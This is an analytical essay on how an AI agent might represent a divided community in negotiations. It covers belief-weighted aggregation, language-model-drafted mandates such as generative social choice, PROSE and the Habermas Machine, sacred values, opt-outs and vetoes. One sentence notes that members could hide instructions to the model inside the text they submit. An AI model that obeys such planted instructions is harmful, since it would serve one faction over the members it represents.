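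Critch's example shows why two people might both agree to an agent that changes the weight it gives each of them according to what it observes. Alice and Bob have a robot that will find a cake and can split it or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that keeps their weights fixed can give both of them an expected value that high.

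But they cannot both be right. The bet always leaves one of them with 30 and the other with nothing, while splitting the cake gives them 40 in total. If their utilities are comparable, this is a milder version of the duel. Pitis notes that such bargains produce a worse result for the group when the agent knows more than its principals, and recommends trying to reconcile their beliefs.

The shift could be large in a divided community. Suppose the counterparty misses its first deadline, which the sixty had thought 20 percent likely and the forty 80 percent likely. The sixty's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the forty's 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the forty now have 73 percent of the total weight. After five such events, the weights of two groups that started equal would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

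Members would have good reasons to reject this rule on reflection. Someone who misjudged a deadline does not care less about forests, and she may regard her say over the community's values as a right of membership she never meant to gamble. Critch's proof also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Many members will never have heard the other side's evidence, and might change their minds if they did. Critch leaves open how to get people to report their beliefs honestly, and insiders who know the counterparty well could gain influence by forecasting its behaviour.

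The rule suits two countries that share a machine better than it suits the members of one community, because each country can knowingly decide what to stake. But even the countries would need more than efficiency, because a policy that serves one country and ignores the other is also efficient, and the theorem leaves out what each would get without a deal.

### How a counterparty could exploit an inconsistent agent

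Suppose the patient and impatient members are due to receive 10 units in year five. The counterparty offers 13 in year six instead, and the members' agent accepts. In year five, the counterparty offers 9.5 immediately in place of the 13. The agent values 9.5 now at 19 in total and 13 next year at 18.2, so it accepts again. Both members are worse off, because they receive 9.5 units in year five instead of the original 10.

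An honest counterparty has a problem too, since it cannot rely on an agent that will want to renegotiate. A contract that rules out changes would protect both sides but also prevent changes that everyone had good reason to want. The danger is much smaller for an agent that makes one deal and carries it out at once.

Dietrich (2021) warns in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group's own members can also exploit its inconsistency. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second man is reckless and does not mind dying, and the two men learn that he does not have a better weapon. The group favours the duel if it averages their original beliefs and then takes account of the news, but opposes it if each man takes account of the news before the group averages their beliefs. A member who controls when the others hear news could therefore control the decision.

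### What the community could give up

Gilboa and colleagues relax full Pareto efficiency by requiring the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then use a weighted sum of their utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. To remove the problem with the timing of news, Dietrich weakens the Pareto principle a little further and combines beliefs with a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. Dietrich proved that, under mild conditions, only rules of this kind make the group fully rational.

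The drawback is that the agent might turn down a deal that every member wants. Before refusing, it should tell them that their reasons conflict, share the evidence and ask again. If they all still want the deal, refusing it would be hard to justify. Mongin argues only that spurious unanimity does not oblige a group to agree, and Gilboa and colleagues do not claim that the duel should not take place.

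**Voting issue by issue.** If members voted only on complete deals, the three workers would reject the sacrifice, but the agent would learn little about their reasons, which it needs to judge the next offer. Members could instead vote only on the underlying questions and let the agent draw the conclusion. That would help the agent judge new offers, but it would force the sacrifice on three workers who all oppose it. Members may also disagree about which questions are the underlying ones.

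A third option is to require a large majority. List and Pettit report that if there are k questions, the accepted answers cannot contradict one another as long as each has the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. With four questions, each accepted answer needs more than three quarters of the members, so fewer than a quarter reject it. Even added together, the members who reject an answer are fewer than the whole group, so at least one member accepts every answer. Her views are consistent, so the answers are too. Many questions would get no answer, which List and Pettit think would paralyse most groups. This is less of a problem for a community that can accept having no deal. In the community of one hundred, an answer would need 76 votes, so the sixty could not settle anything without some of the forty.

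**A fixed utility function.** Jackson and Yariv's result assumes that the group judges the future the same way every year. Millner and Heal drop this assumption and show that a group can then keep to its plans without a dictator, provided each member's weight changes in proportion to her discount factor raised to the number of years passed. After five years, the patient and impatient members' weights are about 95 to 5. The agent then values 13 next year at about 11.4, which is more than 10 now, so it waits as planned.

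Millner and Heal defend this, which may look unfair to the impatient member, with a story about twins who at 60 inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. If a planner came back ten years later and weighted them equally again, Ada would get some of Bertha's savings. The defence works less well for a community whose membership changes. Millner and Heal themselves expect each generation that shares an oil deposit to start afresh, because earlier generations no longer have a voice.

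Pitis proposes a compromise in which current weights gradually replace those set at the start. In a simulated version of the work-and-play example, the agent's preferences shifted over the first ten days towards occasional play. When the initial weights faded slowly enough, the plan was worth 3.198 to the agent on the first day, compared with a maximum of 3.200, and the agent still eventually adopted the new pattern. But it spent 50 days working before it did so, even though its preferences had changed by day ten.

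## Can a language model write a mandate that members recognise as theirs?

A utility function can score only the outcomes its designers thought to describe, and real offers usually include terms they didn't. Suppose a counterparty offers to leave the northern half of a forest alone for thirty years, clear the southern half, and pay for research into whether insects feel pain. The members' exchange rate between nature and suffering gives the agent no value for the research, the time limit or the choice of half. Nobody could have listed this deal in advance and asked members to rate it. A written mandate can cover offers that nobody foresaw, so the agent needs one, and the members need a way to agree on its text.

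Voting alone will not produce a mandate that members recognise as theirs, because voters need a list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Brexit referendum. Voters could choose the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, but nothing in between, even if an intermediate arrangement would have had far more support. Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh let participants write statements and vote on one another's, but these platforms can select only from statements that somebody has written. In generative social choice, a language model writes new statements and predicts how each person would rate them, and a method from voting theory selects which ones to keep.

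### Two queries and a slate

The method produces a slate, a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the people. It uses two kinds of query to the model. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how well a statement captures a person's view. In a generative query, the model receives a group S and a number r, and tries to write the statement that maximises the r-th highest rating in the group. If S has ten people and r is 10, the model has to raise the lowest rating, so the statement tends towards what all ten can accept. If r is 1, only the highest rating counts, so the model can write something that one person loves and the other nine dislike.

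To divide n people among k statements, the algorithm works in rounds:

1. It asks for the statement that n/k of the remaining people would rate most highly, judged by the least enthusiastic of those n/k.
2. It adds the statement to the slate and assigns it to the n/k people who like it best.
3. It sets those people aside and starts again with the rest, until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues proved that if the model answers both queries perfectly, the slate always satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. The condition requires that people can be assigned to the slate's statements in equal numbers without ignoring any group of at least n/k people. An assignment ignores a group if, for some rating θ, there is a statement, on the slate or not, that everyone in the group would rate at θ or higher, while each of them rates their assigned statement below θ.

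The proof starts with the first member to receive a statement in any large group whose members would all rate some statement at least θ. The whole group was still waiting when that round began, so the algorithm could have chosen the group's statement and secured at least θ for n/k people. It chose the best statement available, so she rates the one she received at θ or higher.

### Ten members and a slate of two

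Suppose a community has ten members. Six would give up a unit of nature to prevent 2 units of suffering, and the other four would do so only to prevent 8. All ten members rate four possible statements from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Each of the six | Each of the four |
|---|---|---|
| A. Give up nature for at least 2 units of suffering prevented | 6 | 0 |
| B. Give up nature only for at least 8 | 1 | 6 |
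| C. Give up only damaged land, for at least 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D. Protect nature while reducing suffering | 2 | 2 |

With a slate of two, each statement represents five people. In the first round, the algorithm chooses A because five people rate it 6, and assigns it to five members of the group of six. That leaves one member of that group and the whole group of four. The algorithm then chooses C, which all five remaining people rate at least 3. The four would much rather have B, but the leftover member rates it only 1.

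A slate of B and D would fail the condition, because all six would rate A at 6 and neither B nor D above 2. The condition therefore protects a large group from vague statements as well as hostile ones. But a slate containing A twice would pass. The four would rate A at 0 but could not object, because a large group needs five people.

If the slate had five statements, two people would be enough to count as a large group, and the algorithm would choose A three times and B twice. So whoever sets the length of the slate decides which minorities have a claim to a place on it. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example involving a related guarantee. About 80 percent of the simulated people agreed that pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. With four representatives, a group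 needed 25 percent of the people to be guaranteed one, so the dissenters had no guaranteed place.

Fish and colleagues included equal numbers in the condition partly to prevent a small group from filling the slate. Suppose two of three people share a view, and a slate of three contains one statement for them and two for the third person. Everyone can find a statement she likes, so the slate satisfies an older condition that lacks the balance requirement, even though a third of the people have two thirds of the slate.

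The other reason is that some conditions add up a person's ratings for the whole slate, which can favour bland text. Suppose two people each rate the statement written for them 3 and the statement written for the other person 0, and both rate two vague statements 2 each. The vague pair has the higher total for each person, 4 against 3, but balanced justified representation requires the specific pair. This matters for a mandate because statements that suit everyone tend to be hard to act on, as Low and colleagues found on Habermolt.

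Large communities pose a further problem because the generative query needs information about everyone in S. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model can consider only slightly fewer than n/k people at once, no algorithm can guarantee the condition for every pattern of opinion. Statements that please only the people considered can be chosen over more popular ones. But a random sample is enough if opinions have some structure, for instance when people differ along a few dimensions and prefer statements close to their own position. The required sample size grows steeply with the number of statements but does not depend on the number of members.

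### A trial on abortion policy

In August 2024 Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They recruited 100 US residents who reflected the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants answered open questions about abortion, summarised their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements, giving reasons for their ratings. The median participant spent 26 minutes writing.

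The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both queries. To test the discriminative query, they hid one of each participant's ratings and had the model predict it. The average error was 0.93 on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time.

The generative query was harder because GPT-4o had difficulty identifying which people could agree, although it wrote good statements for a given group. The researchers therefore grouped participants by similarity, then had the model write for each group. Three of the five final statements were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported its legality in cases of special hardship.

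A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements and five that GPT-4o had written in a single attempt after reading all the original answers. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement on a slate to maximise the average rating.

| | Slate from the algorithm | Slate from a single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who answered "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
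| People who answered "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People who answered less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest ignored group found (20 would break the guarantee) | 5 | 9 |

People's average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so they did not simply approve of everything. But the algorithm did only slightly better than the single request, so most of the success may come from the model's skill and from offering people five different positions. The last row is weak evidence too, because the researchers could check for ignored groups using only the ten statements that people had rated.

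The trial shows that five statements can capture the views of most Americans on a familiar issue. It did not test whether members of a community would recognise a text as their own, because the people whose words went into the slate never saw it. Opinion on trading forests for insect welfare is also probably much less settled than opinion on abortion.

### Imperfect queries and a limit on length

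The original proof assumes that the model never makes a mistake. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when it does. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit for the whole slate, so that each group controls words in proportion to its size. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the larger group gets nine tenths of the words.

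Their guarantee depends on four kinds of error. Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β. A statement the model writes may fall short of the intended rating by δ, may attract only a fraction γ of the supporters it could have had, and may be the best only among texts up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. A group then has a claim only if it is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and some possible statement would be rated more than 2β + δ above all those assigned to its members.

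Suppose β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1. A group must then be a quarter larger than usual, and it can lose up to three rating levels. If all its members would call some statement an "exceptional" match, the guarantee ensures only that at least one of them gets a statement she thinks captures her view "well". Fish and colleagues' average error was close to 1, but β is the largest error, which is likely to be much bigger. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the loss of 2β + δ in the worst case, so only better predictions can reduce it.

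They built a working version called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which needs only some text from each person. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews, each from 80 patients, and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each slate could have up to 160 words for the reviews and 164 for Bowling Green, which is two words per patient and four per commenter. The table gives the average rating of people's assigned statements, from 1 to 6, with the share of test statements that exposed an ignored group in brackets.

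| Texts | PROSE | GPT-4o, shown all the texts | GPT-4o, told only the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, ratings evenly spread | 3.42 (19%) | 2.76 (65%) | 2.58 (68%) |
| Birth control, extreme and middling ratings | 3.87 (14%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.77 (41%) |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 (10%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.15 (19%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 3.06 (13%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE did best throughout, and its advantage over a simple request was much larger than in the abortion trial. A tight word limit may explain some of this, since it forces a method to choose whose views to include. Every PROSE slate still ignored some group large enough to deserve better. On the obesity drug, a model that had read none of the reviews came close enough to PROSE that the difference could be due to chance.

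No patient or resident rated anything in these tests. A separate procedure, also using GPT-4o, estimated what they would have thought. Its estimates and the predictions PROSE used were meant to measure the same people's preferences, but they correlated only weakly, so at least one of the two must often have been wrong.

### One statement for everyone

A negotiator would find a single text easier to follow than a slate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes such a text for groups of up to five people. As in the discussions that Jarrett and colleagues studied, people submit opinions, critique a joint statement and receive a revised one. For each version, a language model drafts candidate statements (32, for example), and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. A simulated election then picks the winner using the Schulze method, which Habermolt also uses.

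*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, though only in 56 percent of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The machine's statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did, but the two did not differ significantly in how far they included the minority's position. Groups were less divided afterwards.

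An election by itself does little for a minority. If A, B, C and D were the candidates in the community of ten, the Schulze method would choose A, because six members prefer it to each of the others. Any concession to the four would have to come from the drafting and the critiques, and there is some evidence that it does. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. Several of the machine's builders co-wrote the paper.

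Tessler and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to large groups, where a search for broad agreement might produce short, bland statements. They suggest working in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then look for agreement among clusters of tables. Members could inspect the result at every stage. But an opinion held by one person in ten might be outvoted at all 100 tables and never reach the next stage, whereas a slate of ten statements would have room for it.

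*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. For a community agent, an agreed text could hide the disagreement the agent most needs to take into account. Tessler and colleagues point out that the machine could instead write "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would be more useful to a negotiator than D.

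### Building fairness into each word

The methods so far apply a voting rule only after the model has written a whole statement. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that this lets the model control the agenda, because nobody can see which compromises it made while writing. They instead apply a fairness rule to each token, the word or piece of a word that the model adds at each step.

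A separate language model represents each person and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a statement's tokens gives that person's utility for the statement. The system then searches for the single statement that maximises the lowest utility in the group. In Blair and Larson's tests, this produced a better result for the worst-off person than several other methods, including the Habermas Machine.

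Blair and Larson's other version draws a statement at random, with probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected utility. Suppose the six valued only A, the four valued only B, and p is the chance of choosing A. The product is then largest when p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴ is largest, which is at p = 0.6. They proved that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to obtain a lottery that is better for some of its members and worse for none. They checked this on a toy problem with three possible tokens at each of four steps.

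The weak point is the measure of utility, which is how likely a member's model would be to produce a text. That likelihood depends on style as well as substance, and every additional token can only lower it, so a careful mandate with many clauses would score worse than a slogan. A lottery is also fair only before the draw. Once the agent has mandate A, the four get nothing from having had a 40 percent chance of B.

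### From opinions to instructions

Suppose the community of ten gives its agent a slate of A and B. If a counterparty offers to prevent 10 units of suffering for each unit of nature, both statements support accepting. If it offers 1, both support refusing. The statements conflict on every offer from 2 up to 8. The slate accurately reflects the members' disagreement, but it contains no rule for deciding the offer of 4.

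A slate of one statement would remove the conflict, but also nearly all of the protection. Only the entire community would then count as a large group, so the guarantee would rule out only a text that all ten members could improve on together. The algorithm would choose C, which nobody rates below 3. C is a reasonable compromise and marks a limit as well as a price, but proportional representation plays no part in choosing it.

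A slate therefore works better as material for a mandate than as the mandate itself. The finished text would have to rank the community's aims to determine which the agent gives up first. It would also have to set limits that the agent may not trade away for any offer, such as a ban on clearing old forest, and include a rule for offers on which the groups behind the statements disagree. Members would have to choose that rule themselves, because skilled writing cannot settle it.

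Boehmer and colleagues hope to extend their method to budgets, where residents decide how to spend a city's money. Statements would become projects, word counts would become costs, and the model would have to invent projects that people want and the city can afford. They thought this was beyond GPT-4o but possible for later models. A similar system might draft clauses of a mandate, each giving up some number of units of nature. The difficulty would be that the four care about all of the nature, including whatever the six choose to give up.

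For unforeseen offers, the agent could apply the discriminative query to the offer itself. It would predict how each member would rate the deal with half the forest and the insect research, act if most predictions were clear, and ask members if they were not. A written mandate would still be useful because members can read and dispute two pages of text, while few would check thousands of predictions. It also gives everyone the same standard for judging what the agent did.

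### What if the predictions are wrong?

The algorithms guarantee representation for members as the model describes them. If the model misinterprets members who write in an unfamiliar religious idiom, the slate can be perfectly proportional according to its descriptions and still leave those members out. Kraiczy and colleagues, whose method uses a small set of simulated people to represent millions, state that their guarantee weakens as the simulations become less accurate. Their experiments measured representation only against the simulations.

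That gap can be very wide when a model is given little more than demographic facts. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six such models gave survey answers that differed from the real population's by 23 to 31 percentage points, and no model got the direction of demographic differences right in even half of 110 comparisons. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of group differences right 84 percent of the time, though on different questions. Fish and colleagues' predictions were fairly good because each participant had supplied long answers and several ratings, so a community that wants the guarantee has to ask the same of its members.

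Predictions of members' views also go out of date when members change their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with 391 people in the UK and found the models poor at reproducing how people change their minds. An agent should therefore not assume it knows what members would think of a mandate once they have heard the arguments against it. Some members may also mislead the agent by exaggerating their views or hiding instructions to the model in the text they submit.

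Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". Before a community adopts a slate, members could propose their own statements and vote on them alongside it. If any proposal shows that the slate ignores a large group, the community rejects the slate or replaces it with one that passes. This is the best available safeguard because it uses real votes and works however badly the model performed, but it depends on someone thinking of the right proposal and on enough members voting. Tessler and colleagues would also show people the predictions made about them so that they can correct mistakes, but hardly any of Habermolt's users did so when given a similar chance.

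### Endorsing a text and endorsing its deals

Even if a model perfectly predicts how members will rate a mandate, they may still object to what the agent does with it. Suppose the text tells the agent to give up nature "only for a substantial reduction in suffering". The six take "substantial" to mean 2 units and the four take it to mean 8. All ten might say the text captures their view exceptionally well, but the four would be dismayed when the agent accepted a reduction of 4. This resembles Mongin's bridge, which everyone wanted for incompatible reasons. A system that rewards high ratings could even end up favouring ambiguous wording, since it easily pleases both sides.

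A person who tells a lawyer to settle for a reasonable sum has not approved every settlement that fits the description, so one could reply that all delegation works like this. But she can usually call the lawyer before the lawyer signs, and she chose the lawyer on her own. Tessler and colleagues treat their machine's statements as proposals that people may reject, and Boehmer and colleagues intend their slates to inform decisions rather than automate them. Neither group tested what happens when an agent acts on the text.

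A community could narrow the gap by attaching sample deals to each draft. Beside the word "substantial", for example, members would see that the agent would accept 4 units of suffering for an acre of damaged pasture but refuse 6 for an acre of old forest. They would rate both the text and these decisions, and a clause would be redrafted if its text scored well but its decisions divided members. The samples would have to include hard cases, because easy ones alone would hide the ambiguity again. The samples would also give the agent precedents for new offers, though it would still have to interpret the wording when an offer was unlike any of them.

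## What can the agent do for members who reject the majority's terms?

Even a well-drafted mandate will lead to deals that some members oppose. How the agent can help them depends on why they object.

Some members think the price is too low. The forty, whose rate is 8, would refuse an offer of 4 but accept 9. Others might trade most land at 4 but refuse any price for a particular place, such as the grove where their ancestors are buried. Still others think it is wrong to trade nature at all and do not want the community to negotiate. If the agent recorded one such refusal as an infinite exchange rate, the community's arithmetic and geometric means would also become infinite, and that member would block every deal. The median would hardly change, so an agent that used it would in effect ignore her.

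### How firm are sacred values?

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues defined a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important and therefore forbids comparing with ordinary goods. Their theory predicts that people will be angry with anyone who considers trading a sacred value for such goods, and angrier the longer she considers it, even if she refuses. An agent that asks a believer to name her price for a shrine could therefore lose her trust before talks begin.

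Some people soften these refusals when questioned. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 acts, including cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. Fifty-eight percent said no benefit could justify cutting down the forest, but 69 percent of those students could then think of an exception. Even so, students changed only about a tenth of their absolute answers across the 13 acts. In a later experiment, people who had said that any chance of a harm was unacceptable still accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance more than half the time.

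The alternative to a deal also affects whether people hold out on principle. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009), 212 business students negotiated in pairs, one as a logging company and the other as a Native American tribe that held the forest sacred. Beforehand, some wrote passionately about their principles, while others planned their approach. When both sides expected to do well in court if talks failed, 21 percent of the pairs who had written about principles reached no agreement, compared with 4 percent of the others. When both expected to do badly, writing about principles made no significant difference. The researchers call limits that give way under pressure "pseudo-sacred". But the students were playing roles, and their instructions gave every grove a value in points, so the study is weak evidence about people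 who really hold a forest sacred.

Some people keep refusing even when offered real money. *The price of your soul* reports an experiment in which people could sell their answers to moral questions by signing a document, for a price between $1 and $100. Signing did not bind them to do anything, yet most people refused to sell some of their answers. The most common responses were to ask for $1 or to refuse to sell. An agent should therefore not assume that every limit is a bluff, though it should still check whether a limit covers small risks and small losses.

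### Money and symbolic concessions

Offering more can make matters worse. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises, but only some thought that no benefit to their people could ever justify one. Each person saw a compromise alone, with an added material benefit, or with an added symbolic concession from the other side. For some settlers, the compromise was to give up 99 percent of the West Bank for peace. The material benefit was $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years, and the symbolic concession was for Palestinians to give up their claim to a right of return.

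The material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who had strong preferences but no sacred value at stake, but it increased both among people who held the issue sacred. The symbolic concession generally reduced hostility in the second group, and among settlers it cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter. However, being less hostile to a deal is far from consenting to it, and participants were not voting on a real one.

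Interviews with leaders provide similar evidence. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) recalls that Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, became angry at the suggestion of American aid. Abu Marzouk said an Israeli apology would be important "as a beginning" but not enough. Atran accepts that leaders may have been posturing. He also reports the opposite advice from the political scientist Stephen Walt, who would set moral disputes aside and bargain over things the parties can divide, such as territory.

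A community agent could both seek more prevented suffering for members who object to the price and ask the counterparty to acknowledge publicly what the land means to those who hold it sacred. Such gestures may disadvantage the counterparty, and in the model in *On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods* (Eswaran and Neary, 2018), they make a negotiated outcome possible only under certain conditions.

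The agent could also describe the trade differently. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a forbidden trade once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. Trading away nature to prevent suffering is a tragic choice for members who hold both sacred. If a member doesn't hold both sacred, the agent would be using the same description to talk her out of a limit she meant.

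### Why an opt-out does not protect the forty

An opt-out, under which only the sixty would trade their 60 units, reduces the loss to the forty who object to the terms but doesn't eliminate it, because the forty care about all 100 units. Measured in prevented suffering, each unit traded is a net gain of 2 for each of the sixty and a net loss of 4 for each of the forty. Trading all 100 units gives each of the sixty +200 and each of the forty −400. With the opt-out, they get +120 and −240.

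An opt-out can do more for someone who refuses to trade at all, if she objects to taking part. Baron and Leshner note that people who hold forests sacred often say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing. Such a member may want her name and claim kept out of the deal. The agent could also record her dissent and reasons in the agreement itself. This would not protect the forest, but it would stop the counterparty from presenting the deal as unanimous and give her something to cite if the community reconsidered. These studies did not test whether recognition from one's own side reduces anger as a concession from an opponent does.

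### Changing what the community gives up

The sixty could compensate the forty by paying to protect other land, since money might offend some of the forty and would not replace the forest. Each newly protected unit is worth 8 to each of the forty, so 50 units would make up for a loss of 400. The community would then have given up 50 units overall and prevented 400 units of suffering, which matches the forty's own rate of 8. The sixty would need enough money to buy the land, and each of them would have a reason to let the others pay.

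The agent may have to give up less if it chooses more carefully what to trade. Suppose that 25 of the 100 units are damaged pasture and 75 are old forest. The forty's rate of 8 is an average of 2 for pasture and 10 for forest, while the sixty have a rate of 2 for both. If the agent trades only the pasture, all one hundred members gain 50. An agent that knew only the average rate would miss this deal. However, the counterparty may not want pasture, and the sixty would get only a quarter of what they could gain by trading everything.

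The community could also guarantee a protected minimum. If the forty may exclude 40 units of land from trade, in proportion to their numbers, they will choose forest. The agent can then trade the pasture and 35 units of forest. The forty still lose, but less than under an opt-out that ignores which land the agent trades. A minimum is most useful to a member with a limit, because it can protect her whole grove.

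| Arrangement | Units traded | Each of the sixty | Each of the forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade everything | 100 | +200 | −400 |
| Opt-out, with pasture and forest traded in proportion | 60 | +120 | −240 |
| Minimum of 40 units, chosen by the forty | 60 | +120 | −160 |
| Pasture only | 25 | +50 | +50 |
| Veto on the offer of 4 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A veto protects the forty completely, and it can also improve the offer. If they must consent to a trade of all 100 units, the agent cannot accept less than 8. A counterparty able to pay 9 might then agree to 8.5, and each of the forty would gain 50 and each of the sixty 650. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) cites work by Manzini and Mariotti showing that a group can benefit from requiring unanimity, because the rule in effect lets the most aggressive member set the group's bargaining position. But if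 the counterparty can pay only 6, the veto blocks a trade that would have gained each of the sixty 400.

### Could the forty do better with their own agent?

In cooperative game theory, an agreement is in the core if no subgroup has reason to break away, meaning that none could make all its members better off by acting alone.

If all the land were alike and the forty could leave with their 40 units and appoint their own agent, the sixty would still trade their 60 units, and each of the forty would lose 240. That is better than losing 400, so the forty have reason to leave if the community trades more than 60 units. The sixty have reason to leave if it trades fewer. Only a trade of exactly 60 units is therefore in the core, and it still leaves each of the forty 240 worse off. A trade in the core protects them only from doing worse than they would on their own, which is worth little to them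 because they cannot save the forest without the sixty.

The pasture deal benefits everyone but fails the same test, because the sixty would get 50 from it and could get 120 by leaving. If the community owned the land jointly and nobody could take a share away, the sixty could not make that threat. The rules on leaving therefore affect how much the minority can get by staying.

The core can also be empty, meaning that every agreement gives some subgroup a reason to leave. Suppose a community has three equal factions, and any two can make a deal worth 90 without the third. If all three split 90 equally, any two could leave and share 90 instead of 60. No other division of the 90 helps, because the two factions that get least never have more than 60 between them.

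If a community chooses the clauses of its mandate by approval voting, at least one possible set of clauses is always in the core. In an approval-based committee election, voters approve as many candidates as they like and the election fills a fixed number of seats. If the candidates are clauses and the mandate has room for ten, the forty have a claim to four. A mandate with ten clauses that only the sixty approve is outside the core if all of the forty would prefer four other clauses. Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that the core is never empty with up to eight seats. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) then proved it for any number of seats in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding such a committee.

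The proof assumes that each member either approves or does not approve each clause. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) points to examples where the core is empty because voters value some candidates more than others, or because projects have different costs. Both are likely in a mandate, where one clause might give up a pasture and another an entire forest. Letting the community adopt part of a clause, such as protection for half a forest, would help, since *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) notes that the core is never empty when a committee may include fractions of candidates. The approval model also assumes that members do not mind clauses they did not approve, but the forty would mind very much if the sixty used their six clauses to trade away forest.

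Even without a split, a separate agent could help the forty by arguing for the pasture deal while the community's mandate is being drafted. In the talks themselves, the forty would in effect have a veto if a deal required both agents' consent, but the counterparty could ignore their agent if it could deal with the sixty alone.

### Why members disagree about how hard to bargain

Members can also disagree about tactics when a deal would benefit them all. Anesi and Buisseret modelled a group that makes joint offers to an outsider without knowing how little the outsider would accept.

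Suppose a counterparty can prevent 100 units of suffering in exchange for some units of nature. The community thinks the minimum it would accept is equally likely to be 5 or 10 units. An offer of 10 is certain to succeed, while an offer of 5 has an even chance. If the offer fails, there is no deal.

| | What preventing 100 units of suffering is worth, in units of nature | Expected gain from offering 10 | Expected gain from offering 5 |
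|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the sixty | 50 | 40 | 22.5 |
| Each of the forty | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

The sixty want the safe offer because they have more to lose if talks fail, while the forty prefer to gamble. If the outsider's price is L with probability p and a higher price H otherwise, a member prefers the safe offer when the deal is worth at least (H − pL) ÷ (1 − p) to her. Here that threshold is 15 units of nature.

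Anesi and Buisseret proved that when a group bargains repeatedly with an outsider, each member favours more aggressive offers than she would if she could make every decision herself. A low offer reveals how much the outsider needs, and once the group knows that, its members agree on the best offer. That agreement protects a member who fears that others will control the next round. The result assumes that members' stakes vary from round to round and that they care mainly about the near future. Under the same assumptions, members who badly want a deal keep handing over control to secure it, until one person makes all the decisions.

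The voting rule also affects tactics, though not always in the same direction. *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) presents a model in which collective decisions can lead to more or less bluffing, depending on the payoffs. People in the paper's laboratory experiment behaved broadly as the model predicted. A community agent should therefore ask members how bad it would be if talks failed, as well as what they would accept. Otherwise it might conclude that the forty oppose the deal when they want a tougher offer.

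### The case for the majority

A veto protects whoever prefers the status quo, and they may not be in the minority. Suppose the community had already traded its 100 units and could reverse the deal. If it did, the forty would each gain 400 and the sixty would each lose 200, so the sixty would veto the reversal.

If every objector had a veto, even members who sometimes object could end up worse off. Suppose each of the hundred members objects to one deal in a hundred, independently of the others. About 37 percent of deals would pass, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, and in a community of 1,000 almost none would. If a deal is worth 10 to a member who approves of it and −100 to one who objects, each of the hundred members can expect a total of 890 from a hundred deals without vetoes, but only about 366 with them.

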